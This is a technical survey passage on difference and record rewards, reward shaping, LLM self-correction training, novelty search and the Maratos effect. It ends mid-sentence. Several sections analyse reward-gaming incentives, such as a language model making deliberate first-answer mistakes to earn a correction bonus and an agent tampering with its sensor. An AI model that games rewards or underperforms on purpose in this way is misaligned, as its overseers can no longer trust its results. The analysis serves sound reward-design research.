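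The record reward also doesn't penalise an agent for leaving its best state. A robot that has come within 10 centimetres of its target can wander away and keep all the reward it has received. The agent can gamble without penalty too, since it gains reward if the error happens to fall to a new low and loses none if the error rises. This is a serious fault when a robot has to stay at its target, but it is right when searching for the best solution to a puzzle, because a computer can save the best solution and return it at the end.

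Exact measurement also matters. If the true error never changes but each reading is noisy, the lowest of 100 readings will be about 2.5 standard deviations below average, so an agent can earn rewards by waiting for lucky readings. Combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best arrangement among a huge number, avoids this problem because a program can calculate the value of each arrangement exactly.

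### Searching for a better cut

*Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (Barrett, Clements and colleagues, 2019) applied the record reward to Max-Cut, the task of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the connections between the groups have the greatest total weight. An earlier method, S2V-DQN, builds one group by adding points and cannot remove them. The new method, ECO-DQN, starts from a random division and can move any point between the groups any number of times.

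ECO-DQN receives a reward equal to the amount by which a new cut exceeds the best cut so far, divided by the number of points, and no penalty when the cut gets worse. Since new records become rare, it also receives a small bonus the first time in an episode that it reaches a given *local optimum*, a division that no single move can improve. The agent sees how far its current cut falls short of the best one so far, along with six other observations. These are enough to predict the reward for a new record, but they don't list every local optimum already visited, so the bonus still depends partly on history that the agent can't see.

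After training, the agent regularly made moves that lowered the cut. On one kind of random network with 200 points, it averaged 98% of the best known cut, compared with 95% for S2V-DQN. On another kind, it averaged 93%, compared with 94% for S2V-DQN. Its lead was much larger on networks bigger than those it had trained on.

Barrett and colleagues found that ECO-DQN performed worse than S2V-DQN when they removed either the ability to reverse moves or the extra observations. The second result supports the idea that the agent needs to know its record, but in that test they also replaced the record reward with the plain change in cut value, because the record reward would have been unpredictable without the observations. The drop in performance could come from the missing information, the different reward or both.

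A later paper, Nath and Kuhnle's *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (2024), raises doubts about what ECO-DQN had learned. It compared the agent with Tabu Search, a simple older method that makes the best available move that doesn't repeat a recent one. Tabu Search often matched or beat ECO-DQN. Nath and Kuhnle then replaced ECO-DQN's neural network with a linear regression that used only two inputs for each point: how much moving it would change the cut, and how long ago it last moved. This simpler version did about as well. On one set of 800-point weighted networks, for example, Tabu Search scored 0.978, the regression 0.979 and ECO-DQN 0.972.

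The regression was not given the gap to the best cut. If its reward was otherwise the same as ECO-DQN's, an agent can search well under a record reward without observing its record, at least on this problem. *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (2026) still uses ECO-DQN as a reference, comparing it with search programs evolved with language models.

### Shortening a delivery route

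Wu, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Improvement Heuristics for Solving Routing Problems*, used the same reward for planning routes. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of places. In the vehicle routing problem, the tour must also return to a depot whenever the vehicle reaches its capacity. The agent starts with a complete tour and repeatedly picks a section to reverse, a move known as *2-opt*. It accepts every new tour, even a longer one, but earns a reward only when the tour is shorter than the shortest so far. The reward is the difference in length.

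They trained the policy with an actor-critic method on runs of 200 steps for the travelling salesman problem and up to 480 for vehicle routing, then let it search for up to 5,000 steps. The table shows average tour lengths for problems with 100 places. The attention model learns to build tours from scratch, and the fixed rule always takes the best 2-opt move and restarts at random when it gets stuck.

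| Method | Travelling salesman | Vehicle routing |
|---|---|---|
| Best conventional solver | 7.76 | 15.64 |
| Record-reward policy, 5,000 steps | 7.87 | 16.03 |
| Attention model, 5,000 samples | 7.93 | 16.12 |
| Fixed rule, 5,000 steps | 7.94 | 16.55 |

The learned policy beats the fixed rule with the same kind of move and the same number of steps, so it has learned something useful about which moves to make. It doesn't beat the conventional solvers, but Wu and colleagues say they didn't aim to. They didn't train a version with the difference reward, so the advantage over the fixed rule may not come from the record reward in particular.

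Their agent observes only the current tour. The same move from the same tour can therefore earn a reward early in a run and nothing later, and the agent cannot tell the two cases apart. This evidently didn't prevent learning, perhaps because new records are frequent in short training runs that start from poor tours. Later designs, including *Learning 2-opt Heuristics for the Traveling Salesman Problem via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and *Scaling Combinatorial Optimization Neural Improvement Heuristics with Online Search and Adaptation* (2024), include both the current tour and the best tour so far in the state. The 2020 paper reports better results than Wu and colleagues.

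Discounting discourages these agents from taking many steps to reach a new record. A bad move carries no penalty by itself, but it delays the next reward. ECO-DQN uses a discount factor γ of 0.95, so a record 20 steps away counts for 36% of its value. Barrett and colleagues suspect that this keeps the search close to solutions the agent has already found. Wu and colleagues used 0.99 for the travelling salesman problem, so a record is discounted that much only when it is about 100 steps away.

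In *Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a policy improves a population of solutions at once and draws on a shared memory of candidates it has visited. Each solution's path has its own record, and the policy's reward is any improvement on that record plus a second component. The paper rewards new records instead of every small gain so that the policy can make a solution temporarily worse on the way to a better one.

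## When the agent can affect the starting error or the measure itself

Without discounting, difference rewards add up to E(0) − E(T), so an agent gains as much by raising the first error as by lowering the last. This is a problem if the agent acts before the first measurement, but harmless if E(0) is a baseline fixed before the agent acts.

A cleaning robot might be rewarded for the decrease in the amount of dirt on the floor. Say the floor has 3 units of dirt and a bin holds another 7. If the first measurement comes before the robot moves, tipping over the bin gives a reward of −7 and cleaning everything up then gives 10, so the total is 3 whether or not the robot tips over the bin. If the first measurement comes just after the robot tips over the bin, the total is 10.

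The obvious remedy is to measure the starting error before the agent's first action. This is harder when a language model revises its own work, because the designer wants to measure improvement from the model's first answer, which is itself an action.

### A bonus for correcting an answer

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a language model two attempts at each problem. After the first, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct the solution if so. They used the same instruction whether or not the answer was right. The attempts receive scores r1 and r2, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The error is 1 − r, so it falls by r2 − r1 between attempts.

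Their method, SCoRe, pays each attempt its own score and adds a bonus of α(r2 − r1), with α = 10. If both attempts received credit for all the rewards, each would be trained on the total:

r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1) = (1 − α)r1 + (1 + α)r2

For any α above 1, the first score has a negative weight. At α = 10 the total is −9r1 + 11r2, so a model that could solve the problem straight away would earn much more by getting it wrong first and then correcting it.

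SCoRe instead gives the bonus only to the second attempt and uses a discount factor of 0 between attempts, so the first attempt is trained on r1 alone. The table compares the two arrangements.

| First answer | Second answer | SCoRe's reward for the first | SCoRe's reward for the second | Total, if both attempts shared it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
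| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Under SCoRe, a right first answer always earns 1 more than a wrong one, so starting badly earns no direct reward. With a discount factor γ between attempts, r1 would have a weight of 1 − γα in the first attempt's return, which turns negative once γα exceeds 1. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, which leaves a weight of +0.2, but with α = 10 the weight would have been −7.

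In the second reward column, a right second answer earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether the first answer was right or wrong. Without the bonus, it would earn only 1 more. The first answer is already fixed when the second attempt begins, so the −10r1 in the bonus acts as a baseline, and the expected gradient for the second attempt is 11 times as large. The bonus therefore mainly gives the second answer more weight relative to the first answer and to a penalty for drifting from the original model. Subtracting the first score also reduces noise when the two scores tend to agree.

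Kumar and colleagues were worried about a different failure. When they trained a model on its second answer without precautions, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't widen, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as real correction. Their main precaution is a first stage of training that rewards only the second answer and strongly penalises any change in the model's first answers. The second stage trains both answers with the bonus.

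On 500 competition maths problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash originally scored 52.6% on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. After SCoRe, the scores were 60.0% and 64.4%. Without the bonus, they were 60.0% and 62.6%. The bonus did not visibly lower first-attempt accuracy here, and with it the model solved nine more of the 500 problems on the second attempt. In the coding experiment, which used Gemini 1.0 Pro, first-attempt accuracy on HumanEval fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. The fall amounts to two problems, which is too few to suggest that the model was learning to make its first attempts worse.

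### When first answers did get worse

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, observed the failure that SCoRe's credit assignment avoids. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write short Python programs in two attempts, where r is the share of unit tests that a program passes. Both attempts receive credit for the same total:

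R = (r2 − r1) + γr1

Here γ is a weight on the first score, not the usual discount on later rewards. With γ = 0, only the improvement counts. Cho and colleagues report that training then often increased the difference by lowering r1. This demonstrates the inflated starting error that the theory predicts in this setting.

With γ = 1, the total is r2. A difference reward gives the same total if it starts from a fixed score of zero before the first attempt, because the rewards are then r1 for the first step and r2 − r1 for the second. This total removes the incentive to start badly, but it brings back the problem Kumar and colleagues had, where the two answers were nearly identical and there was no self-correction. With γ = 2, the total is r1 + r2, which rewards both answers equally, and training was unstable.

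Cho and colleagues settled on γ = 0.5, which makes the total reward r2 − 0.5r1. The first score still has a negative weight, so a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1, while two right answers earn 0.5. Yet training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's first-attempt accuracy on test problems from 9.0% to 45.0%, and the trained model solved 54.2% at the second attempt.

A likely explanation is that small models rarely change their answers. If the second answer copies the first, the total is 0.5r1, so a better first answer raises it. More generally, a better first answer raises the total whenever more than half of the improvement carries over to the second. With γ = 0, the total for copying is zero however good the answer is. The compromise therefore works only while enough of the improvement carries over, and a model that became very good at correcting its mistakes would again have an incentive to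 make them in its first answer. The rise from 9.0% also overstates the improvement, because an earlier round of training on other data had lowered the model's score. The original model solved 43.8% with three worked examples in its prompt.

SCoRe's penalty on changes to first answers failed as a precaution on these small models. Cho and colleagues present the penalty as a defence against deliberately poor first answers, though Kumar and colleagues introduced it to stop second answers from repeating the first. When Qwen2.5-1.5B's second answer was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Penalising changes to the first answer therefore kept the second from changing too, and training collapsed. Training didn't collapse for a version of Qwen first trained to give two different answers. *PAG* (2025) skips the separate first stage and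 trains the model to judge its own answers as well as write them.

Another solution is to treat the first answer as fixed context while training the revisions, which makes the starting error a true baseline. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) does this in one stage of training a model to write code that reproduces a chart. The model writes one first answer and then several alternative revisions of it, which can earn a bonus for scoring higher than the first answer. First answers improved even though this stage treated them as fixed, presumably because the same network writes both.

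Some reward tables may favour an agent that makes a mistake and then fixes it. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, penalises needless or harmful revisions, and gives 0 for no revision. A corrected answer and one that was right from the start both earn the reward for final accuracy, so the corrected one earns more in total. If the first draft shares the credit, the agent could gain by making a deliberate mistake, though this risk is hypothetical and inferred from the reward values.

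Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, write that the exploit "has been observed in this codebase", but give no figures. They train a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, rule on that argument and then answer again. A right first answer earns 1, a right ruling 0.4 and a right final answer 1. The reward for the final answer doubles if both the first answer and the one proposed in the argument were wrong. After a wrong first answer, a model can earn at most 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, the same as for being right throughout, so making a mistake on purpose gains nothing and risks ending on a wrong answer.

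Under this reward, first-answer accuracy averaged over nine benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. Abbasloo and Cheng treat this only as a check, because accuracy rose under every reward they tried. When they reran SCoRe with α = 10 and separate rewards for each attempt, first-answer accuracy also rose, to 55.3% for Qwen and 32.9% for Gemma. The Gemma figure is about 4 points below those for the other trained versions, but it varied widely between runs, and SCoRe uses half its training steps to keep first answers close to the original model's.

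### When the error belongs to the learner

In work on curiosity, the error is often the learner's own prediction error, and the reward, called *learning progress*, is the decrease in that error over time. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a curious agent for improvements in its predictions rather than for the prediction errors themselves.

Rewarding learning progress instead of prediction error matters when part of the world is random. Suppose an agent watches coin flips, which it codes as 0 and 1. Its best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. An agent rewarded for its prediction error would receive 0.25 per flip forever and might never look at anything else. Learning progress on the flips is zero on average, because the error doesn't fall. It is also zero for anything the agent has already mastered, so an agent rewarded for progress spends its time on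 what it can currently learn.

In the 2000s Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan used this idea to let robots choose their own activities. Their system divides the robot's experience into regions, tracks the prediction error in each, and compares its recent average with an earlier one. The robot mostly chooses actions in the region where the average is falling fastest.

How the learner measures progress determines whether it ignores noise. In 2017 Alex Graves and colleagues used learning progress to choose which task a neural network should practise next. One of their signals measures how much the error on an example falls when the network trains on it. Suppose the correct output is randomly +1 or −1 and the network predicts 0, for a squared error of 1. Training moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the correct output, so the error on that example falls to 0.81. This fall counts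 as progress, even though the network's expected error on the next example has risen to 1.01. Another of their signals avoids this problem by measuring the change in error on a fresh example from the same task.

Forgetting can also let an agent earn reward in a loop. Suppose practice lowers an agent's error on a skill from 10 to 2, which earns 8. The agent then practises something else, and its error on the first skill rises back to 6. If the system tests both skills all the time, the agent loses 4 as it forgets and earns 4 as it relearns, so the cycle earns nothing. But if the system measures a skill only during practice and takes a new baseline each time, forgetting doesn't reduce the agent's reward. The agent could then earn 4 repeatedly by alternating between skills that it can't retain together. A similar gap in measurement affected the robot that drove away from its goal with its camera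 facing forward.

This exploit is hypothetical and requires an agent that plans for future learning progress. Graves and colleagues chose tasks with a *bandit* algorithm, which favours options that recently gave high rewards and doesn't plan ahead. It may return to a forgotten task, but it doesn't choose tasks in order to cause forgetting.

Penalizing forgetting can even be harmful when progress is used to choose practice tasks. If the network's score on a task drops by 3, signed progress gives that task −3 and ranks it below tasks the network has mastered, which get 0. The network then practises it less and forgets more. In 2017 Tambet Matiisen and colleagues therefore used the absolute change in score, so that the network practises a task more when its score is rising or falling.

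Using the absolute change rewards both halves of a cycle, so losing 4 and regaining 4 gives a reward of 8. It also makes noise look like progress, because random rises and falls no longer cancel. If single readings have a standard deviation of 1 and the system compares averages of 25 readings, the average absolute change on a task that never improves is about 0.23. Averaging more readings reduces this error but makes the system slower to detect real progress.

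### Potentials that change during learning

The theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes a fixed potential, whereas a measure based on what an agent has learned changes as it learns. In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. Their shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent reached state s and t′ is the time at which it reaches s′. The proof is the same cancellation as before. The potential that the agent receives on arriving in a state is exactly the one it gives back on the next step, whatever has happened to the function in between. In an endless run with bounded potentials, the total is −Φ(s₀, 0), the negative of the potential at the start.

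Suppose the toy robot stands still at error 3 with γ = 0.9 and tampers with its sensor so that the same place now reads 1. With Φ = −E, that step earns 3 − 0.9 × 1 = 2.1 instead of 0.3, but each later step of standing still earns only 0.1. The discounted total is 2.1 + 0.9 = 3, the same as without tampering. The undiscounted difference reward, however, gives the robot 2 for the false reading, and the robot keeps the 2 if the run ends there.

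Devlin and Kudenko's protection depends on the stored value. If a program instead recalculates both potentials with the latest version of the function, a change in the measure no longer cancels. A robot that makes its sensor read 10 instead of 3 would then earn 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 for every step it stands still, or 10 in total. Even the correct form protects only against changes made after shaping begins. The total shaping reward equals the first recorded error, so an agent that can raise that error beforehand still gains.

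### The dispute over arbitrary advice

Designers often know which actions are good but not how to express this as a potential. If an expert recommends the same action in two neighbouring states and gives it a potential of 1 in both, the undiscounted shaping reward for moving between them is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent earns no shaping reward for following the advice. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed letting the expert specify any reward R† for following the advice and having the agent learn a matching potential.

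The potential is a second table of values, for pairs of states and actions, which the agent learns with −R† as the reward. Once these values have settled, they satisfy, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so the shaping reward equals the advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that shaping lowers the optimal Q-values by only the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a), so the best policy should stay the same if the second table starts at zero.

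They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the opposite corner and advice that gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Adding the advice directly to the task reward makes looping more rewarding than reaching the goal. At their discount factor of 0.99, moving right and left forever yields about 50, while going straight to the goal yields about 32. The agent given the advice directly found a loop and got worse over time. The agent with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than one without advice.

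But the two claims conflict, because a shaping reward that reproduces any advice on average should also reproduce the effects of bad advice. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof. From time t on, the shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the current potential. Using the initial potential instead is correct only for the first state and action of the run. When the agent compares actions in later states, the potential is no longer zero and differs between actions.

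Devlin and Kudenko's result survives this criticism because their potential depends only on the state, so it can't favour one action over another.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a 2-by-2 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an expert who gave 1 for each move away from it. Even with γ = 0.3, an agent one step from the goal can get more reward by following this advice than by finishing the task. Finishing earns 1, while stepping back, returning and repeating this forever earns 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10. The agent using the 2015 method didn't learn the best policy, and more exploration didn't help. By the same reasoning, the agent on the larger grid should eventually have looped too, but it didn't within the 100 episodes of each run, possibly because its second table was still changing.

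The correction is to choose the action with the highest sum of shaped Q-value and current potential. With it, the agent learned the best policy despite the bad advice. But when the expert instead rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Good advice makes the potential of the recommended actions more and more negative. The correction adds the latest potential, which is lower than the potentials that shaped earlier rewards, so it discourages the actions that the expert recommends.

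Behboudian and colleagues therefore propose policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the task reward and keeps the advice in a separate table, Φ. It chooses the action with the highest value of Q − ξΦ, where the weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that, the advice no longer directly influences the agent's choices, and the usual guarantees for the learning algorithm apply.

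PIES learned faster than an agent without advice on the larger grid and on a pole-balancing task, and it recovered from the bad expert on the small grid. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned how long the advice lasted, using 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance. The agent is guaranteed to recover from bad advice eventually, but there is no guarantee about how much training it will waste first.

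## When reducing the error leads away from the goal

Even when an error measure is accurate, fixed and safe from tampering, reducing it can lead an agent away from its goal. For example, a robot may know its straight-line distance to the goal to the millimetre but have to increase that distance to get around a wall.

### The price of a detour

A robot stands on a grid with the goal three squares straight ahead and a wall directly in front of it. The error is the number of moves it would need if the wall weren't there, which is 3. The wall ends two squares to the side, so the only route goes two squares sideways, three forwards and two back. Along this route the error goes 3→4→5→4→3→2→1→0, and the difference rewards return

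−1 − γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + γ⁶

Waiting at the wall earns 0 on every step.

| Discount factor | Waiting | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0 | −1 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0 | −1.02 |
| γ = 0.95 | 0 | 2.13 |

The detour is slightly worse at γ = 0.5 than at γ = 0, because half of the second loss counts and the gains come too late to make up for it. The robot's preference changes at about γ = 0.755.

The wider the wall, the higher γ must be for the detour to be worthwhile. If the wall ends k squares to the side, the error rises by k before it falls by k + 3. At γ = 0.95, the detour is worthwhile for k = 6, with a return of 0.14, but not for k = 7, with a return of −0.43. Raising γ to 0.99 extends the limit only to k = 15. With no discounting, every detour that reaches the goal returns 3.

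### Staying at the wall for two different reasons

At γ = 0.5, waiting is the best policy under the difference reward, so more training only makes the robot more certain to wait. At γ = 0.95, the detour is the best policy, but the robot may never learn it. Suppose the robot has learned early on to avoid moves that raise the error, and makes one only a tenth of the time. It then reaches the end of the two-square wall in about one attempt in 100. From there, going back lowers the error as much as going on, so it may still turn around. If the wall ended six squares away, the robot would reach the end about once in a million attempts.

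Potential-based shaping prevents the wrong policy from being optimal, but a robot that hasn't yet seen what follows the detour's first move still has a reason to stay where it is. Waiting forever and finishing give the same total shaping reward, so a task reward for finishing makes the detour the better choice for any γ above 0. But with Φ = −E and γ = 0.95, the first sideways move, which raises the error from 3 to 4, earns 3 − 0.95 × 4 = −0.8, while waiting earns 0.15.

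In *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), agents received a single reward at the end of each run, which was 1 for reaching the goal and otherwise minus the final distance to it. Reaching the goal therefore earned the most reward. But in a simulated maze, agents trained with PPO moved into a corridor that brought them near the goal and did not reach it in any of five training runs. Two methods designed to learn from the goal reward alone did little better, each succeeding in one run out of five. *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient* (2020) reports a similar result on a map with obstacles, where another standard algorithm failed both with a distance penalty and with a reward only at the goal.

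Trott and colleagues' remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs the policy twice from the same start. Unless a run reaches the goal, its reward is

min(0, distance from the other run's end point − distance from the goal)

Suppose one run ends at the wall in the grid example, at error 3, and the other ends just past the corner, at error 4. The two end points are three moves apart, so the second run gets a reward of 3 − 4 = −1. If both runs end at the wall, each gets −3. A run can now get more reward by ending somewhere else, even if that is farther from the goal. If the run that ended closer to the goal didn't reach it, the method also usually leaves that run out of the update, so the policy doesn't settle at the wall. With this change, PPO reached the goal in all five runs.

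### Searching for novelty instead

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, went further and ignored the distance to the goal. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. To do this, they kept a population of networks, let the highest-scoring ones reproduce, and made random changes to the offspring. Their method, NEAT, starts with small networks and adds nodes and connections over time.

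One version scored each network by how close the robot was to the goal at the end of its run. The undiscounted sum of difference rewards would rank the networks in the same order, because the intermediate distances cancel. A second version, *novelty search*, scored each network by how far the robot's final position was from those of other robots, measured as the average distance to the nearest few. These other positions came from the current population and an archive of earlier robots with unusual end points. A third version assigned scores at random. All three used the same settings.

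| Map | Novelty | Distance to goal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

The medium map has dead ends near the goal, but the distance score still led to a solution in every run, taking about 56,000 evaluations on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty. On the hard map, the robot must first move much farther from the goal, and the distance score was no more useful than a random one. Again, the score had the right optimum, since nothing beats reaching the goal, but selection eliminated the networks that could have led there.

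The map with missing walls shows that novelty search depends on the maze being enclosed. Once robots can leave, they can keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside without learning anything about the maze.

Even in a closed maze, the designer has to decide what counts as new behaviour. Final position is a convenient choice there because success also means ending in a particular place. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, tested the effect of this choice with an artificial task in which only one of four points on a grid mattered. When the novelty score used only that point, the search needed about 63,000 evaluations. When it used all four, 29 of 70 runs failed even after 2 million. When they treated pairs of positions as the same behaviour although one had better prospects than the other, only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. They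 conclude that a good description of behaviour may be as hard to find as the solution itself.

Large search spaces are also a problem for novelty search. Cuccu and Gomez found that novelty alone had no advantage over ordinary selection on a task with many more possible solutions. *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* argues that in the long run the method behaves like uniform random sampling of behaviours. Such sampling is still useful, because nobody can sample behaviours directly, but it covers a large space slowly. In *Desperately Searching for Something*, Bowman and Grindrod (2022) measured how well a randomly grown archive fills a space. Small balls around the archive's points took up about 43% of a region in two dimensions, but only 0.5% in six.

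*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) also found an advantage for novelty search in deceptive mazes. Novelty search solved a "very hard" maze in 85 of 100 runs, while search by distance never solved it. For larger problems, the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes novelty as an addition to the task score, not a replacement. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) likewise distinguishes pure novelty search from a version that adds the novelty and task scores.

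*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) studied evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the new candidates. The novelty of a model's proposals didn't predict how good its final solution was, but how often it improved on the best solution so far did. That correlation is partly true by construction, since the final solution is the result of those improvements. The novelty finding is better evidence against rewarding novelty for its own sake.

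### The Maratos effect

An error measure can also mislead where there is no dead end. In *constrained optimisation*, a program looks for the point with the lowest objective among those that satisfy a constraint. A standard method, sequential quadratic programming (SQP), builds a simple model at the current point, with a quadratic objective and a linear constraint, and steps to the model's solution. Close to the true solution, these steps converge very fast. Farther away they can go wrong, so programs often check each step with a merit function such as

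objective + μ · |constraint violation|

A lower value of the merit function is better, and μ sets the weight of the violation. If a step doesn't lower that value, the program rejects it and tries a shorter one.

*Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022) explains that on some problems a full step can increase both the objective and the constraint violation, however close the program is to the solution. Any merit function that increases with both will then make the program reject the step, which is known as the *Maratos effect*.

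A standard example minimises 2(x² + y² − 1) − x on the circle x² + y² = 1. The bracketed term is zero on the circle, so the solution is the point with the largest x, (1, 0). *A Unified Funnel Restoration SQP Algorithm* (2024) starts from (0.707, 0.707). The full SQP step, (0.5, −0.5), follows the tangent and leaves the circle. The table uses μ = 2, and its last two rows show remedies.

| Point | Distance to solution | Objective | Violation | Merit |
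|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.765 | −0.707 | 0 | −0.707 |
| One full step | 0.293 | −0.207 | 0.5 | 0.793 |
| One full step, corrected | 0.043 | −0.905 | 0.063 | −0.780 |
| Two full steps | 0.035 | −0.894 | 0.070 | −0.753 |

The first full step covers 62% of the distance to the solution, but the merit function rises by 1.5. The merit also rises from closer starting points. From a nearby point on the circle at distance d, a full step lands at distance d²/2, so 0.1 becomes 0.005. The merit falls only for steps shorter than a quarter of the full length, and falls most at an eighth. An eighth-length step reduces the distance from 0.1 to only about 0.088. *An SQP method for equality constrained optimization on manifolds* (2020) describes how this effect can slow convergence near the solution from superlinear, where each step removes a growing share of the remaining distance, to linear.

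A *second-order correction* changes the step itself. The program measures the constraint violation after the full step, 0.5, and adds the shortest move that would cancel it if the constraint were linear. Here that move is (−0.177, −0.177), which brings the point back towards the circle and the merit below its starting value. *A Sequential Cubic Programming Method with Second-Order Complexity Guarantees* (2026) notes that correcting every iteration can take a lot of computation, and its algorithm computes a correction only when the actual improvement is smaller than the model predicted. In *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026), the solver shortens the step if the correction fails.

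A program can instead tolerate a temporary rise in the merit. A *watchdog* strategy accepts full steps for a few iterations and returns to a saved point if the merit hasn't fallen enough by then. In the example, a second full step, calculated with the same curvature in the model, brings the merit below its starting value. *Modified Line Search Sequential Quadratic Methods for Equality-Constrained Optimization* (2024) describes a method that keeps the usual test and relaxes it only when it detects the Maratos effect.

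The discount factor γ plays a similar role for a learning agent. If an agent received the fall in merit as its reward, the two full steps would earn −1.5 and then +1.546. The agent would prefer taking both steps to standing still only if γ were above 0.97.

The remaining option is to change the merit function. The *augmented Lagrangian* is

objective − λc + (ρ/2)c²

where c is the signed violation, x² + y² − 1, and λ is the constraint's multiplier, which measures how strongly the best objective depends on the constraint. With λ = 1.5 and ρ = 1, the same full step lowers this function from −0.707 to −0.832, so the program accepts it. According to *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software*, Powell and Yuan showed that the Maratos effect can't occur with this merit function in an SQP method that adjusts the length of its steps.

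### What a better guide requires

For the robot at the wall, the corresponding change is to measure the error as path length instead of straight-line distance. The error then starts at 7 and falls by 1 on every move of the detour, so even an agent with γ = 0 takes it. But the designer needs a map that shows the wall and a program that finds the shortest path on it. If an action can fail or some ground is slow, the expected number of actions is a better measure, but computing it also requires knowing how the robot moves.

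*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) proposes learning such a measure by training a network to predict the discounted reward from each state. If the only reward comes at the goal, the prediction gets lower as more actions remain, so it can serve as a potential. The network can learn this only from runs in which the reward was reached, so a person or an agent has to reach the goal first. Even a correct path length isn't always enough, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar found with agents that saw only a small patch of their grid.

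A designer without a map can choose γ to allow for the longest necessary retreat, if they can estimate its length. Potential-based shaping avoids that calculation. With either method, the agent still has to find the detour. Sibling Rivalry helps it do so without a map, but requires a distance measure that applies between any two end points and control over where each run starts. Novelty search requires a description of behaviour that separates promising attempts from pointless variety.

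The remedies for the Maratos effect need different information. A second-order correction needs the slope of the constraint, and the augmented Lagrangian needs an estimate of λ, which programs usually refine during the run. A watchdog needs only a limit on the number of bad steps and a saved point to return to. A computer program can easily return to a saved point, but a robot may not be able to, for example if it has driven off a ledge.

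## Learned progress measures for robots

Measuring a path's length requires a map, and many robot tasks have nothing comparable. No sensor can measure how far a crumpled towel is from being folded. For such tasks, researchers train a model to estimate progress from camera images and use its estimates to reward the robot. Even designers who can measure progress exactly must decide how much to reward it.

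### Progress that a designer can measure

In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described Swift, a racing drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They trained its policy in simulation with PPO and rewarded it at each step mainly for reducing its distance to the centre of the next gate. This is a difference reward whose target changes each time the drone passes a gate. At that step, both distances in the subtraction must be measured to the same gate, or the drone would receive a large negative reward for passing it. A full lap returns the drone to the same place with the same gate ahead, yet earns a large positive total. This violates the closed-loop condition but is harmless here because the task is to fly laps.

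The progress term depends only on distance, so Swift's reward needed other terms. A drone that flies into a gate keeps the progress reward it has collected, so a crash brings a penalty and ends the episode. Swift also works out its position partly from camera images of the gates, so another term rewards it for keeping the next gate in view. Further penalties discourage violent or jerky commands.

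Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2019), in *Good Robot!*, trained a robot arm to stack four cubes and measured progress by the height of the stack. A successful grasp or placement earns a fixed reward multiplied by the current height as a fraction of the goal. If the stack gets lower, the reward is zero. That rule alone would let the robot repeatedly knock the stack over and collect rewards for rebuilding it. In the full method, an action that reverses progress also gets a return of zero, so it gets no credit for later rewards. Success in simulation rose from 13% with an earlier method to 100%, and Hundt and colleagues found that the treatment of reversals contributed most.

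A more recent example has several kinds of progress in one task. Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fiatlux*, present a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid robot has to place a ladder under a light fixture, climb it, replace the bulb and put the old one in a crate. For each subgoal with a target position, they measure the distance d that remains and divide by the distance d₀ at the start of the episode:

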